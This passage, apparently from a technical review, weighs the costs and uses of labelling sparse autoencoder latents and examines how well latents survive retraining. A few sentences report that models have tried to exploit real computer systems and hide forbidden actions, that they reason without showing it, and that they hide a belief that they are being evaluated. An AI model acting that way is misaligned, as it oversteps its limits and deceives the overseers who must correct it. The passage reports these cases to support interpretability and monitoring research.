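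The other cost is checking for false alarms, which is expensive even though generating an automatic label is nearly free. As the previous section showed, it takes about 24,000 inactive texts to establish that a label for a latent as rare as GPT-2's no. 2150 is right at least half of the time. Testing that many texts at the detection price for Llama 3.1 70B costs $1.41 per latent, or about $185,000 for the dictionary. This is more than the two minutes of human time would have cost.

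### Why a narrow label can be worth having

A label that names an exact phrase avoids most of that bill, because a plain text search can do the checking.

Narrow labels are also easier to write in a standard form. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) replaced free-text labels with descriptions in a structured language. The structured labels were as accurate as free-text ones, but shorter and more consistent. Consistency would help with latent 2150, whose two labels differ in a way a program can't easily detect.

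A latent that nobody needs is not worth labelling, even if the label would be easy to test. The best evidence that rare latents carry useful information comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (Yang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), which paired up entries that mean the same thing in different formal systems, such as the class "trainstation" in one database and "RailwayStation" in another.

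Their method has a language model read each entry in context and records which latents are active, and how strongly, on the entry's own tokens. It then multiplies each latent's average activation by a weight for rarity:

weight = log(N / (1 + n))

Here N is the number of entries, and n is the number of those entries on which the latent is active. Negative weights count as zero. Among 1,000 entries, a latent active on 999 gets a weight of 0, and one active on nine gets 4.6. The method compares two entries by the cosine similarity of their weighted lists.

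The correct match for "trainstation" ranked fifth using the model's ordinary activations and first using the weighted latents. Two latents for railroads and stations accounted for 93% of the similarity between the weighted latents. Across all the knowledge-graph and ontology terms (entries in databases and structured vocabularies) that Yang and colleagues analysed, latents active on fewer than 0.1% of ordinary tokens usually accounted for 87–94% of the similarity in correct matches.

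Those percentages partly reflect the method's weights, which favour rare latents. Without the weights, latents active on more than 1% of tokens accounted for 56–91% of the similarity, depending on the task. The accuracy of the matches is better evidence. One task was to match statements of the same mathematical problem in two proof languages, Lean 4 and HOL Light. The score was the average of 1/rank for the correct answer, so 1 is perfect and always ranking the correct answer second gives 0.5.

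| Representation (Gemma 2 9B) | Score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary activations | 0.54 |
| SAE latents without rarity weights | 0.49 |
| Random dictionary with rarity weights | 0.35 |
| SAE latents with rarity weights | 0.90 |

Learned latents and rarity weights each did poorly without the other. Scores on this task also rose with dictionary width, from 0.82 at 16,000 latents to 0.94 at a million. On a similar task with another proof language, Metamath, the gains levelled off at about 65,000 latents.

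This is good evidence for keeping rare latents in the analysis, but weaker evidence for labelling them, because the labels played no part in the matching. They only helped afterwards, to explain the results. In one failure, the method paired a Chinese term for "has first name" with "has name". The Chinese term and both English candidates shared the same top latent, and its label, "variable names in programming code", suggests that the model was responding more to the form of the terms than to their meaning. The cut-off of 0.1% is also nearly eight times the density of latent 2150, so the result covers many latents that are broader than one for a stock phrase.

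### Finding quirks, tracing circuits and comparing models

Some habits of language models are very narrow. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for accidental correlations in the post-training data of Tulu 3, an open language model. They found that math prompts in a particular format trigger the phrase "I hope it is correct" in the model's answer. A text search could have found the phrase only if someone had already thought to look for it.

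The method for finding correlations runs each document through a "reader" model and records each latent's highest activation. It then finds pairs of latents that occur in the same documents more often than chance predicts. Many such pairs are obvious, such as "dog" and "pet", so the method drops pairs whose labels have similar meanings. A wrong label can therefore make it drop a surprising pair or keep an obvious one.

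Jiang and colleagues tested the SAE method on known correlations by planting ten texts among 990 ordinary ones. Some of the ten were in Croatian and full of emojis, and others discussed the rules of baseball in slang. The method recovered the planted correlations. A language model that read the same collection found them only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts.

The same approach can compare models. Jiang and colleagues gave ten models the same prompts, passed all the answers through one reader model, and looked for latents that were active more often on one model's answers than on the others'. Grok-4, for instance, clarified ambiguous questions more often than the other nine. The comparison used 3.5 million tokens, while two methods that relied on language models alone used 25–28 million. In comparisons between two sets of answers, the difference was only about twofold.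 The approach needs only one labelled dictionary, because the labels describe the reader model's latents. But it compares what the models wrote, so it can't show whether two of them have the same latent for "Once upon a time".

Research on circuits looks inside the model, which often requires narrow labels. *Position* lists several from a study that traced how a model writes rhymes and adds numbers, including "something that ends in 'it'" and "two-digit numbers in the 10-20 range". Replacing the first with "poetry", or the second with "numbers", would remove the detail that explains the model's next word.

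### The case against

A narrow latent explains very little of a model's activity. In the Gemma SAE that Yang and colleagues used, an average of 114 latents are active on each token. A thousand latents as rare as latent 2150 would together account for about 0.13 of those 114, or roughly 0.1%. Someone who wants to understand most of the model's activity on an ordinary page of text would have to label a large part of the dictionary.

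A latent may also fail to capture a real feature. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data with known features. Three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, despite explaining about 71% of the variance. Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose, but this result is reason to doubt that an arbitrary latent deserves careful study.

The most influential negative results concern practical tasks. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained detectors for harmful chatbot requests on about 4,000 prompts. They tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, which included unfamiliar jailbreaks (wordings designed to get round a model's refusals). Their baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the model's activations.

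The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used a single SAE latent could not fit the training data. Detectors with about 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but were clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than one trained on the original activations, so the SAE had evidently discarded relevant information. Smith and colleagues lowered the priority of basic SAE research because of this and similar findings elsewhere.

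*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE-based classifiers with ordinary ones on 113 tasks. The SAE versions had no overall advantage, even when training data was scarce, unbalanced or wrongly labelled. Simpler methods also did about as well as SAEs at finding accidental correlations and poor data. This weakens the argument from the "I hope it is correct" example, since a simpler search might have found that habit too.

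It is unclear how much the DeepMind results count against labels. Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, argued that even a perfect SAE might not have won the comparison, because a detector limited to a few readable concepts won't necessarily generalise better. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the decision rested on several failures, and that useful applications should not have been so hard to find if SAEs were as good as people had hoped.

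Harmful intent is also a very broad concept. An SAE may divide it among many latents, so the failure of a single latent is only weak evidence about latents for fixed phrases. But for narrow latents, the alternative method is even better. A text search finds every "Once upon a time" with almost no effort, so a labelled latent has little value as a detector of the phrase. It is more useful for studying how the model processes the phrase, or for drawing attention to a phrase that nobody had considered.

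### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues base their argument in *Position* on this distinction. In the tasks where SAEs lost, the researchers named the concept in advance, for example to detect harmful intent or to make a model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge. In the tasks where SAEs did well, the concept was the answer to a question such as "What makes readers click on a headline?" Such an answer may be familiar once someone has found it, and is unknown only in the sense that the researcher could not have specified it beforehand.

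An SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activations, so a classifier trained on the originals starts with an advantage. A prompt is hard to beat for changing a model's output because developers train models to follow instructions. But an SAE's dictionary provides a list of candidate concepts, which neither a classifier nor a prompt does.

The argument fits narrow labels well, though it doesn't settle whether SAEs are the best tool for discovery. In the exchange with Marks, another DeepMind researcher said it was still unclear whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than methods that work without access to a model's activations, or without a large initial cost. Marks estimated that only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability comes from discovering unexpected problems, and that most of it comes from overseeing a model's reasoning when no clean training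 data exists for what one wants to detect. A narrow label could help there too, if it identified a misleading cue that someone wanted to remove.

### What the large laboratories now want from interpretability

Google DeepMind's team has since moved further from aiming for a complete description. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes the team's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to work on specific safety problems.

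Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team had historically tried to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the past year, it had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes models at other levels of abstraction. The team now concentrates on detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't express and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

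Lindsey says that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor by reading what they write. Lindsey also says that Claude and other systems have attempted to exploit real computer systems and cover up forbidden actions, and that the team has to find out why. These investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. An investigator therefore needs reliable descriptions of the few hundred latents that were active at the time, and has little use for the rest of the dictionary.

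The investigator may not need a dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. They used the method in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and it revealed cases in which the model's belief that it was being evaluated did not appear in its output. These descriptions need no stored labels, but their wording varies, so it is easier to count how often the same thing happens in a million texts with a fixed set of latents.

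A more radical objection is that researchers could label the model's own neurons instead. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that most neurons in current models can be understood without an SAE. Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In*, which described the neuron that responds to both cats and cars, and now attributes much of this apparent mixing to flaws in old network designs and weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the design of one image network, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. If the same holds for language models, much of the effort spent on labelling SAE features would be better spent on labelling neurons.

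### Four labelling policies

Labelling every latent takes little work if the labels are generated automatically and nobody tests them. It also makes the dictionary searchable. Jiang and colleagues, for example, selected latents whose labels mentioned tone or another chosen property, then used them to group documents by that property. The main risk is that people treat untested labels as established facts.

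Labelling the most frequent latents first gives the most coverage per label. Smith and colleagues similarly recommend weighting latents by frequency when judging a whole SAE. Suppose 99,900 latents with perfect labels are each active on 0.05% of tokens, and 100 latents with useless labels are each active on 50%. The average latent has an excellent label, but half of the latents active on a typical token have a useless one. For specific questions, though, frequent latents are often the least informative. Yang and colleagues found that, before they added the rarity weights, a latent labelled "mathematical or programming notation" and active on 99% of tokens was among the five largest contributors to 99% of correct matches. Its label did not explain any particular match. Labelling in order of frequency would also leave the latent for "Once upon a time" until very late.

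Ranking latents by their effect on behaviour is closer to what most users want, but the ranking depends on how they average the effect. Suppose that removing a story-opening latent changes the prediction loss by 1 on each of the 130 tokens per million where it is active, and removing a broad latent changes the loss by 0.01 on each of its 100,000 active tokens per million. The broad latent has the larger total effect, 1,000 against 130, but the narrow one has 100 times the effect on each token where it is active. Averaging over all tokens therefore favours frequent latents again, while averaging only over the tokens where each latent is active can rank narrow ones higher.

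This policy can also keep latents that seem meaningless when judged only by their inputs. Paulo and colleagues describe one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words connected with reputation. The texts that activate it have no simple description, and its label scored only 0.6 on detection, where guessing would give about 0.5. However, the policy requires measuring latents' effects before choosing which to label, which means running the model many times with different latents removed. Faster methods give only approximate estimates.

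Labelling on demand means labelling a latent only when it turns up in an analysis. Jiang and colleagues came close to this, reusing 61,521 existing labels for a dictionary of 65,536 latents and relabelling only the 200 latents with the largest differences when they compared models. Slower methods are reasonable for a set that small. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built a system that proposes competing explanations for a latent, writes prompts to distinguish between them and revises the explanations after each test. Its labels were better than those from a single attempt. The disadvantages of waiting are the delay and the lack of a searchable dictionary.

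It usually makes sense to combine two of the policies by giving every latent a quick draft label, so that there is an index to search, and then carefully labelling only the latents that come up in later analysis.

### An expected-value example

How much the policies differ depends on numbers that nobody has measured well. The following assumptions are only meant to be plausible:

- Someone needs to know what a given latent does with a probability of 4%. In Yang and colleagues' analysis of 2,315 matches, 5,252 of the 129,642 available labels came up, which is about 4%.
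- When someone needs the latent, a correct label is worth $5 (ten minutes at $30 an hour), and a wrong one costs $10 because it sends the person after a false lead.
- An automatic label with a detection score costs 0.6 cents and is right 80% of the time.
- A careful label costs $1 and is right 95% of the time.

Each time someone needs the label, an automatic one is then worth 0.8 × $5 − 0.2 × $10 = $2, and a careful one is worth 0.95 × $5 − 0.05 × $10 = $4.25.

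| Policy | Net value per latent | For 131,072 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic labels for everything | 0.04 × $2 − $0.006 = $0.074 | about $9,700 |
| Careful labels for everything | 0.04 × $4.25 − $1 = −$0.83 | about −$109,000 |
| Careful labels on demand | 0.04 × ($4.25 − $1) = $0.13 | about $17,000 |

Careful labelling on demand does best in this calculation, which ignores the delay. Labelling by frequency or by effect would mean making careful labels in advance for a chosen subset of latents. This pays only if each chosen latent has at least a 24% chance of being useful ($1 divided by $4.25), so the ranking would have to pick latents about six times as likely to come up as the average one.

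The accuracy of automatic labels matters more than their price. If only two-thirds were right, the losses from wrong labels would cancel the gains, so the labels would be worth nothing even if they were free. The share of latents that people need also matters. Jiang and colleagues relabelled 200 of 65,536 latents, or 0.3%. If people needed only that share, labelling every latent automatically would only roughly break even.

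An average can also hide one very valuable discovery. If finding a fault through a single latent were worth $100,000 to the developer, it would add 76 cents per latent to the value of labelling the whole dictionary. Carefully labelling every latent would then nearly break even, provided that nobody would have found the fault another way.

Reuse in other models seems to strengthen the case for making careful labels in advance. Each label is worth 17 cents per model (0.04 × $4.25), so if labels carried over perfectly and for free, using one in six models would repay its $1 cost.

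Suppose instead that only half of the other models have a matching latent, and that looking for a match and checking it costs 10 cents per model. If someone checks every model in advance, each additional model adds 0.5 × $0.17 − $0.10, or −1.5 cents, so reuse increases the loss. If people check only when they need the latent, each additional model adds 0.04 × (0.5 × $4.25 − $0.10), or about 8 cents, and eleven additional models are needed to recover the 83 cents lost on the first.

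On-demand labelling gains from reuse sooner. The first person who needs the latent pays $1 to label it. The next person, working in another model, pays 10 cents to look for a match and needs a new label only half the time, so their average cost falls from $1 to 60 cents.

That saving of 40 cents assumes that the check never accepts a false match. A fresh careful label has a net value of $3.25, while a label copied to the wrong latent costs $10, so each wrong copy is $13.25 worse than a fresh label. If more than about 3% of reuse attempts end in a wrong copy, labelling every latent from scratch would be cheaper. Lowering that share by one percentage point is worth about 13 cents per attempt, which is more than the assumed price of the check.

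## Checking that the latent survives retraining the autoencoder

If a search for a "Once upon a time" latent in a second model fails, the model may lack the feature, or its SAE may have failed to learn a latent for it. Retraining the first model's SAE with different random seeds shows how often an SAE misses a feature that the model has. If the latent usually disappears when the seed changes, its absence from the second model's SAE is very weak evidence that the second model lacks the feature.

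SAEs produce readable latents even for networks with random weights, and retraining also helps to expose these. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained SAEs on GPT-2 and on an untrained copy. A large share of the latents for GPT-2 reappeared in almost every retraining, but that share was far smaller for the untrained copy.

### Feature splitting

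Suppose a small dictionary has one latent that is active whenever a sentence has opened with "Once". A wider dictionary has room for more detail, so it may split this latent into two, one active in "Once upon a time" and the other in sentences like "Once the rain stopped, we left". This is called feature splitting. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an example in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, where one latent was for tokens starting with a small "l" and another was for tokens starting with a capital "L". Splitting does little harm to labels, since both halves are easy to describe, but a narrow latent may exist only in dictionaries above a certain width.

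A small dictionary can also lack a latent for a phrase. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs for GPT-2 small with 768 and 1,536 latents. The larger one had a latent for "make sure", while the closest latents in the smaller one had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. Where the "make sure" latent was active, the smaller SAE's reconstruction error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, compared with 0.29 for the larger SAE. The smaller SAE evidently lost some of the information about the phrase rather than just spreading it over other latents. The larger dictionary had 657 latents with no close counterpart in the smaller one, and on average they showed a similar pattern.

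### Feature absorption

Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose GPT-2 has two features on the token "time". One, with direction p, means the sentence contained "Once". The other, with direction c, means the phrase "Once upon a time" is complete. Let p and c be perpendicular unit vectors. The first feature is present whenever the second is, but not vice versa.

1. An SAE with one latent per feature has both active on "time", each at 1. Together they rebuild p + c, and the L1 penalty is 2λ.
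2. If the phrase latent's direction changes to (p + c)/√2, which also has length 1, that latent can rebuild p + c alone with an activation of √2, or about 1.41.
3. The encoder can then keep the "Once" latent inactive whenever the phrase is complete, and leave it unchanged everywhere else.

The reconstruction is still perfect, but the penalty on "time" has fallen from 2λ to 1.41λ, so training favours the change. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but the change frees one of its k places for another latent.

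The "Once" latent is now inactive at the end of the best-known phrase that starts with the word, although its label fits everywhere else. The phrase latent is still active in the right places, but removing it also removes the information that the sentence contained "Once".

Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a simulation with four features and four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the SAE absorbed the broader feature into the narrower one's latent. They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this situation.

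In one of Gemma's SAEs, they found a latent that was active on most tokens starting with "s" but not on "short", where a latent for that word was active instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main latent's cosine, but the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Removing it sharply reduced the model's preference for "S" as the first letter of "short". After they took the "starts with S" component out of the latent's direction, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in SAEs that were wider or had fewer latents active per token.

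Absorption can make a stable label look unstable. If one training run absorbs "Once" into the phrase latent and another doesn't, the two phrase latents are active on the same tokens, but the cosine between their directions is 1/√2, or about 0.71, when the "Once" and phrase components are equally strong. If the "Once" component is 1.5 times as strong, the cosine is 0.55. A test with a threshold of 0.7 would accept the first pair and reject the second, even though the same label fits all of them.

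The same incentive can produce latents that combine several features. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, with 2,304 latents, on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents. The second SAE used about four latents to rebuild each direction. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital "E". The breakdowns were partial, explaining 55% of the variance in the directions. Still, Leask and colleagues concluded that no single width is likely to give a complete list of indivisible units, and that people should choose a width to suit their task. A latent for "Once upon a time" in one dictionary could correspond to several latents in another, such as ones for "Once", story openings and set phrases.

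### How many latents come back

Measuring stability requires pairing up the latents of two dictionaries, because each dictionary lists its latents in arbitrary order. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) uses the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose latent A₁ has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with B₁ and 0.8 with B₂, while A₂ has 0.85 with B₁ and 0.1 with B₂. Both A₁ and A₂ are closest to B₁, but only one can be paired with it. Pairing A₁ with B₁ leaves A₂ with B₂, for a total of 1.0. The algorithm instead pairs A₁ with B₂ and A₂ with B₁, for a total of 1.65.

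Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the outputs of one MLP layer in Pythia 160M. They used the same eight billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the random seed. They then paired the latents twice, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this test, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

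The share was almost the same without the one-to-one rule, when each latent was matched to its nearest neighbour even if another latent already had that match.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. On average, about 35% of the latents in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same independent 42% chance of recurring in each run, only 0.58⁸, or about 1.3%, would be missing from all eight. So some latents must recur in most runs and others in almost none.

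Gerasimov and colleagues measured this with 96 TopK SAEs for GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. About half of the latents in a given SAE reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of runs. This is well above the 42% for Pythia, but the test was easier because it required a cosine of 0.7 between decoder directions only.

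### What affects the share

The type of SAE matters a great deal. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between SAEs trained with an L1 penalty than between TopK SAEs, even with a similar number of active latents. Gerasimov and colleagues got the same result for GPT-2, but the more stable SAEs reconstructed the activations less well:

| SAE type | Latents active per token | Variance explained | Latents in at least 95% of runs | Latents in at most 5% of runs |
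|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |

Allowing more latents to be active in a TopK SAE lowers stability. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* found that, in Pythia-70M, 64% of latents were stable with 64 active per token, 56% with 128 and 3% with 256. The last setting is extreme, since the activation vectors have only 512 dimensions, but the trend helps to rule out absorption as the main cause of seed dependence. Absorption becomes less common as more latents are active, so if it were the main cause, stability should rise.

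The evidence on dictionary width is less consistent. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in wider dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues compared widths from 16,384 to 65,536 latents. As width increased, the share of very unstable latents fell from 22% to 9% in one early GPT-2 layer but rose in some layers of Pythia and Gemma.

Stability also varies with depth. With 16,384 latents, 22% were very unstable in GPT-2's layer 4 and 3% in layer 10. Paulo and Belrose found lower overlap in the early and last layers than in those between. Two of the story-opening latents come from these low-overlap layers, GPT-2's no. 2150 from layer 1 and Llama's no. 10136 from the last layer, so they would be the first to retest.

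Longer training helps, up to a point. The share of very unstable latents in GPT-2 levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of fresh data while keeping the number of training steps fixed. They used Paulo and Belrose's criterion to compare each SAE for Gemma 2 2B with one of the same type trained on 500 million tokens.

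| Training tokens | BatchTopK: same partner in both pairings | BatchTopK: shared | ReLU: shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 47% |

Reconstruction after 25 million tokens was already close to that of the full run, so a good reconstruction score doesn't show that the individual latents have settled. Agreement between the two pairings doesn't show this either. One pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6 matched a latent for medical topics with a latent for mathematical expressions and code.

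Even these percentages may be too high for runs with different seeds. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list have the same index number in both dictionaries, which is very unlikely unless the runs started from the same weights. Shared seeds can also affect comparisons of public SAEs. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection, started from the same seed.

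### Rare latents and readable latents

Narrow latents are rarely active, and Paulo and Belrose's results are mixed on whether rarity makes a latent unstable. The most frequently active latents in their base SAE recurred in all eight other SAEs, and the least active recurred in none. Between these extremes, many latents found in only one run were active more often than latents found in all of them. In *Neighbor Crowding*, frequency alone predicted stability only slightly better than chance. Ranking by frequency placed the stable latent above the unstable one in 61% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

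Being easy to interpret doesn't reliably show that a latent will survive retraining either. Shared latents had better detection scores on average, but some latents found in only one run scored very well. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.87, compared with a dictionary average of 0.72, but its partner in the other run responded to characters inside longer words. Someone might carefully label a narrow latent like this and then fail to find it in another model.

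The wording of a label is more informative about a latent's stability. Among labels with detection scores above 0.7, Gerasimov and colleagues found the word "substring" in 39% of those for very unstable latents and 11% of those for very stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. Typical unstable latents responded to "Tor" or "wr" at the start of a word, while stable ones included latents for "so as to" and "no longer".

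The comparison included 1,020 very unstable latents and 6,547 very stable ones, so about 42 of the first group and 2,095 of the second had "phrase" in their labels. Of these phrase latents, 98% were very stable, compared with 87% of all the latents in the two groups. That is encouraging for the "Once upon a time" latent, but many of the labels described types of phrase rather than one fixed string. The average unstable latent was also active on 0.18% of tokens, about 14 times the density of latent 2150, so the comparison may include few latents as narrow.

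### The case for stable features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that SAEs do find a fixed set of features, starting with the most common. They assume that a model builds its representation of an input x from M "atomic" features:

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

Here aᵢ is the direction of feature i and zᵢ(x) is its strength. M may be very large, but at most K features are present in any one input.

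Let pᵢ be the share of inputs that contain feature i, and number the features from most to least common. If a dictionary has room for m latents, the combined frequency of the features that don't fit is

T(m) = pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + … + p_M

The recovery principle is that a well-trained dictionary of width m contains a close match for every feature with

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that depends on how close the match has to be, but not on m or M. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, so the dictionary keeps the common features and adds rarer ones.

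The proof requires the dictionary's loss to be within a constant factor of the best possible, the number of active latents to equal K, and each feature in any pair to sometimes occur without the other. (A separate theorem covers features like "Once" and the full phrase, where one always accompanies the other.) The directions must also be distinct enough that each activation breaks down into them in only one way. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that it is poorly understood whether real SAE dictionaries meet this last kind of requirement.

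The guarantee is also weak for rare features. Suppose that pᵢ is proportional to 1/i², so the second most common feature is a quarter as frequent as the first. T(m) is then roughly proportional to 1/m, and if C were 1, the guarantee would cover about √m features, which is 64 for a dictionary of 4,096 latents and 362 for one of 131,072. It would cover a feature as rare as latent 2150 only if the features that don't fit in the dictionary had a combined frequency of at most 0.013%, or about one occurrence in 7,700 tokens.

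Peng and colleagues found far more stability in experiments than the theorem guarantees. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, one from Google's Gemini family and one based on Llama. With the cosine threshold again at 0.7, 73% of the directions in a 4,096-latent dictionary for the Gemini model had a match in every larger dictionary, from 8,192 latents to 131,072. For the Llama-based model, 69% did. When they compared activations instead of directions, the figures were 60% for the Gemini model and 66% for the Llama-based one.

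They also trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on different collections of text, such as one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Pairs of these SAEs shared 26–59% of their directions. As a baseline, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most. Its directions depended much more on the text, with a median overlap of 1% and a maximum of 15%.

The theory also predicts that broad features lost through splitting come back in wider dictionaries. In the Gemini model, one latent in a dictionary of 512 was active on at least 88% of the inputs starting with "ab", "ah", "ap" or "as". With 2,048 latents, the best latent for the initial "a" covered all the "ah" inputs but only 24–39% of each of the other groups, which had latents of their own. With 131,072 latents, a single latent again covered at least 93% of each group. This drop in coverage disappeared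 when the smaller dictionaries had as many latents active per input as the largest one, so too few active latents may have caused it.

This suggests a remedy for absorption, but it could make the dictionaries less reproducible, as allowing more active latents did in TopK SAEs for ordinary language models.

### How far the two results conflict

The percentages conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. About 70% of 4,096 latents is roughly 2,900. Even if all of these are in the dictionary of 131,072, they make up only 2% of it. Paulo and Belrose's 30% for Llama is about 39,000 latents. A dictionary can therefore contain a few thousand very stable latents for common features and tens of thousands that change from run to run. Peng and colleagues also found that more common features were more likely to persist.

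The comparisons across training data are even closer, since the 26–59% range includes Paulo and Belrose's 42% for Pythia. The two papers differ mostly in interpretation. Peng and colleagues emphasise that unrelated dictionaries would share almost nothing, while Paulo and Belrose emphasise that a complete inventory of features would be almost entirely shared.

A more serious reason not to apply the first result to story-opening latents, such as those for "Once upon a time", is that they describe individual tokens. An embedding model produces one vector for a whole text, so its features describe whole texts. Peng and colleagues call the residual stream, where latent 2150 comes from, a natural next place to test their theory.

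Gerasimov and colleagues offer an explanation that fits both sets of results. Individual unstable latents rarely reappear, but as a group they occupy much the same part of the activation space in every run. They showed how this can happen by simulating 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 all lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the first 80 in nearly every run, but a latent for one of the 20 had only about a 25% chance of reappearing, because the SAEs found the plane each time but divided it up differently.

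If the features for "Once upon a time", "Long ago" and "There once was" lay close together in this way, one training run might produce a latent for each phrase and the next might produce latents that mix the phrases. The mixed latents would still carry the information, but none of them would fit the label "Once upon a time". Gerasimov and colleagues note that this mechanism may not explain every unstable latent.

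If no match is found, the simplest further check is to run the new SAE on a few hundred occurrences of the phrase and see which latents are active on "time". If one latent is active in almost all of them and rarely elsewhere, it is probably the same latent with a changed direction, as in the absorption example. If several latents are regularly active together, that suggests the new dictionary has split the feature. If only latents for common words such as "time" are active, the new SAE probably has no latent for the phrase.

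### Checking without retraining

Training extra SAEs takes a lot of compute, and many people who use public dictionaries can't do it. *Neighbor Crowding* describes a test that needs less compute and predicts stability from six statistics of a single SAE. The most useful is a latent's average cosine similarity with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Surprisingly, latents in crowded regions were more stable than isolated ones. Matched latents were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while second-best matches had a correlation of at most 0.03. This suggests that latents in crowded regions don't match simply because a similar direction is easier to find there.

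The six statistics together ranked a stable latent above an unstable one 87% of the time. A predictor fitted on Pythia-70M reached 77% on GPT-2 small when the statistics were rescaled for the new model, but did worse than chance without rescaling.

The method left out latents that were active fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens. Latent 2150 would be active about 170 times in a sample of that size, so it would qualify. Llama's latents 77341 and 10136 would be active about 79 times and need a larger sample. A ranking that is right 87% of the time is good enough for choosing which latents to label first, but not for deciding whether a particular latent would survive retraining.

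People who can train several SAEs can also combine them into one dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the latents that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE, and its labels had slightly better detection scores (0.85 against 0.82). Careful labels for such a dictionary would be less likely to describe a latent that appeared in only one run by chance.

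### What a missing latent shows

Suppose that someone thinks there is an 80% chance that a second model has a feature for "Once upon a time". If the model has it, there is a 30% chance that its SAE has a recognisable latent for it, in line with the overlap for Llama 3 8B. If the model doesn't have it, assume that the SAE never has such a latent. The person searches the dictionary and finds nothing. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model has the feature is now

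(0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.56 / 0.76 ≈ 0.74

The search lowered the probability by only six percentage points, because an SAE with a 30% chance of success would usually find nothing even if there were something to find.

Finding a latent is much stronger evidence. Suppose the search turns up a false match in 5% of the models that lack the feature. A match then raises the probability that a model has the feature from 0.8 to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.01), or 0.96.

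Searching more dictionaries for the second model seems an obvious way to strengthen the negative result. How much it helps depends on whether the runs are independent:

| SAEs searched without success | Probability of the feature if each SAE has an independent 30% chance | Probability if 30% of features appear in every SAE and 70% in none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| 8 | 0.19 | 0.74 |

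Gerasimov and colleagues' results are closer to the last column, since most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in very few. If an SAE misses a feature, another SAE of the same design trained with a different seed will often miss it too. Changing the SAE's width or type, or testing the model's activations on the phrase directly, should therefore reveal more than another run with the same settings.

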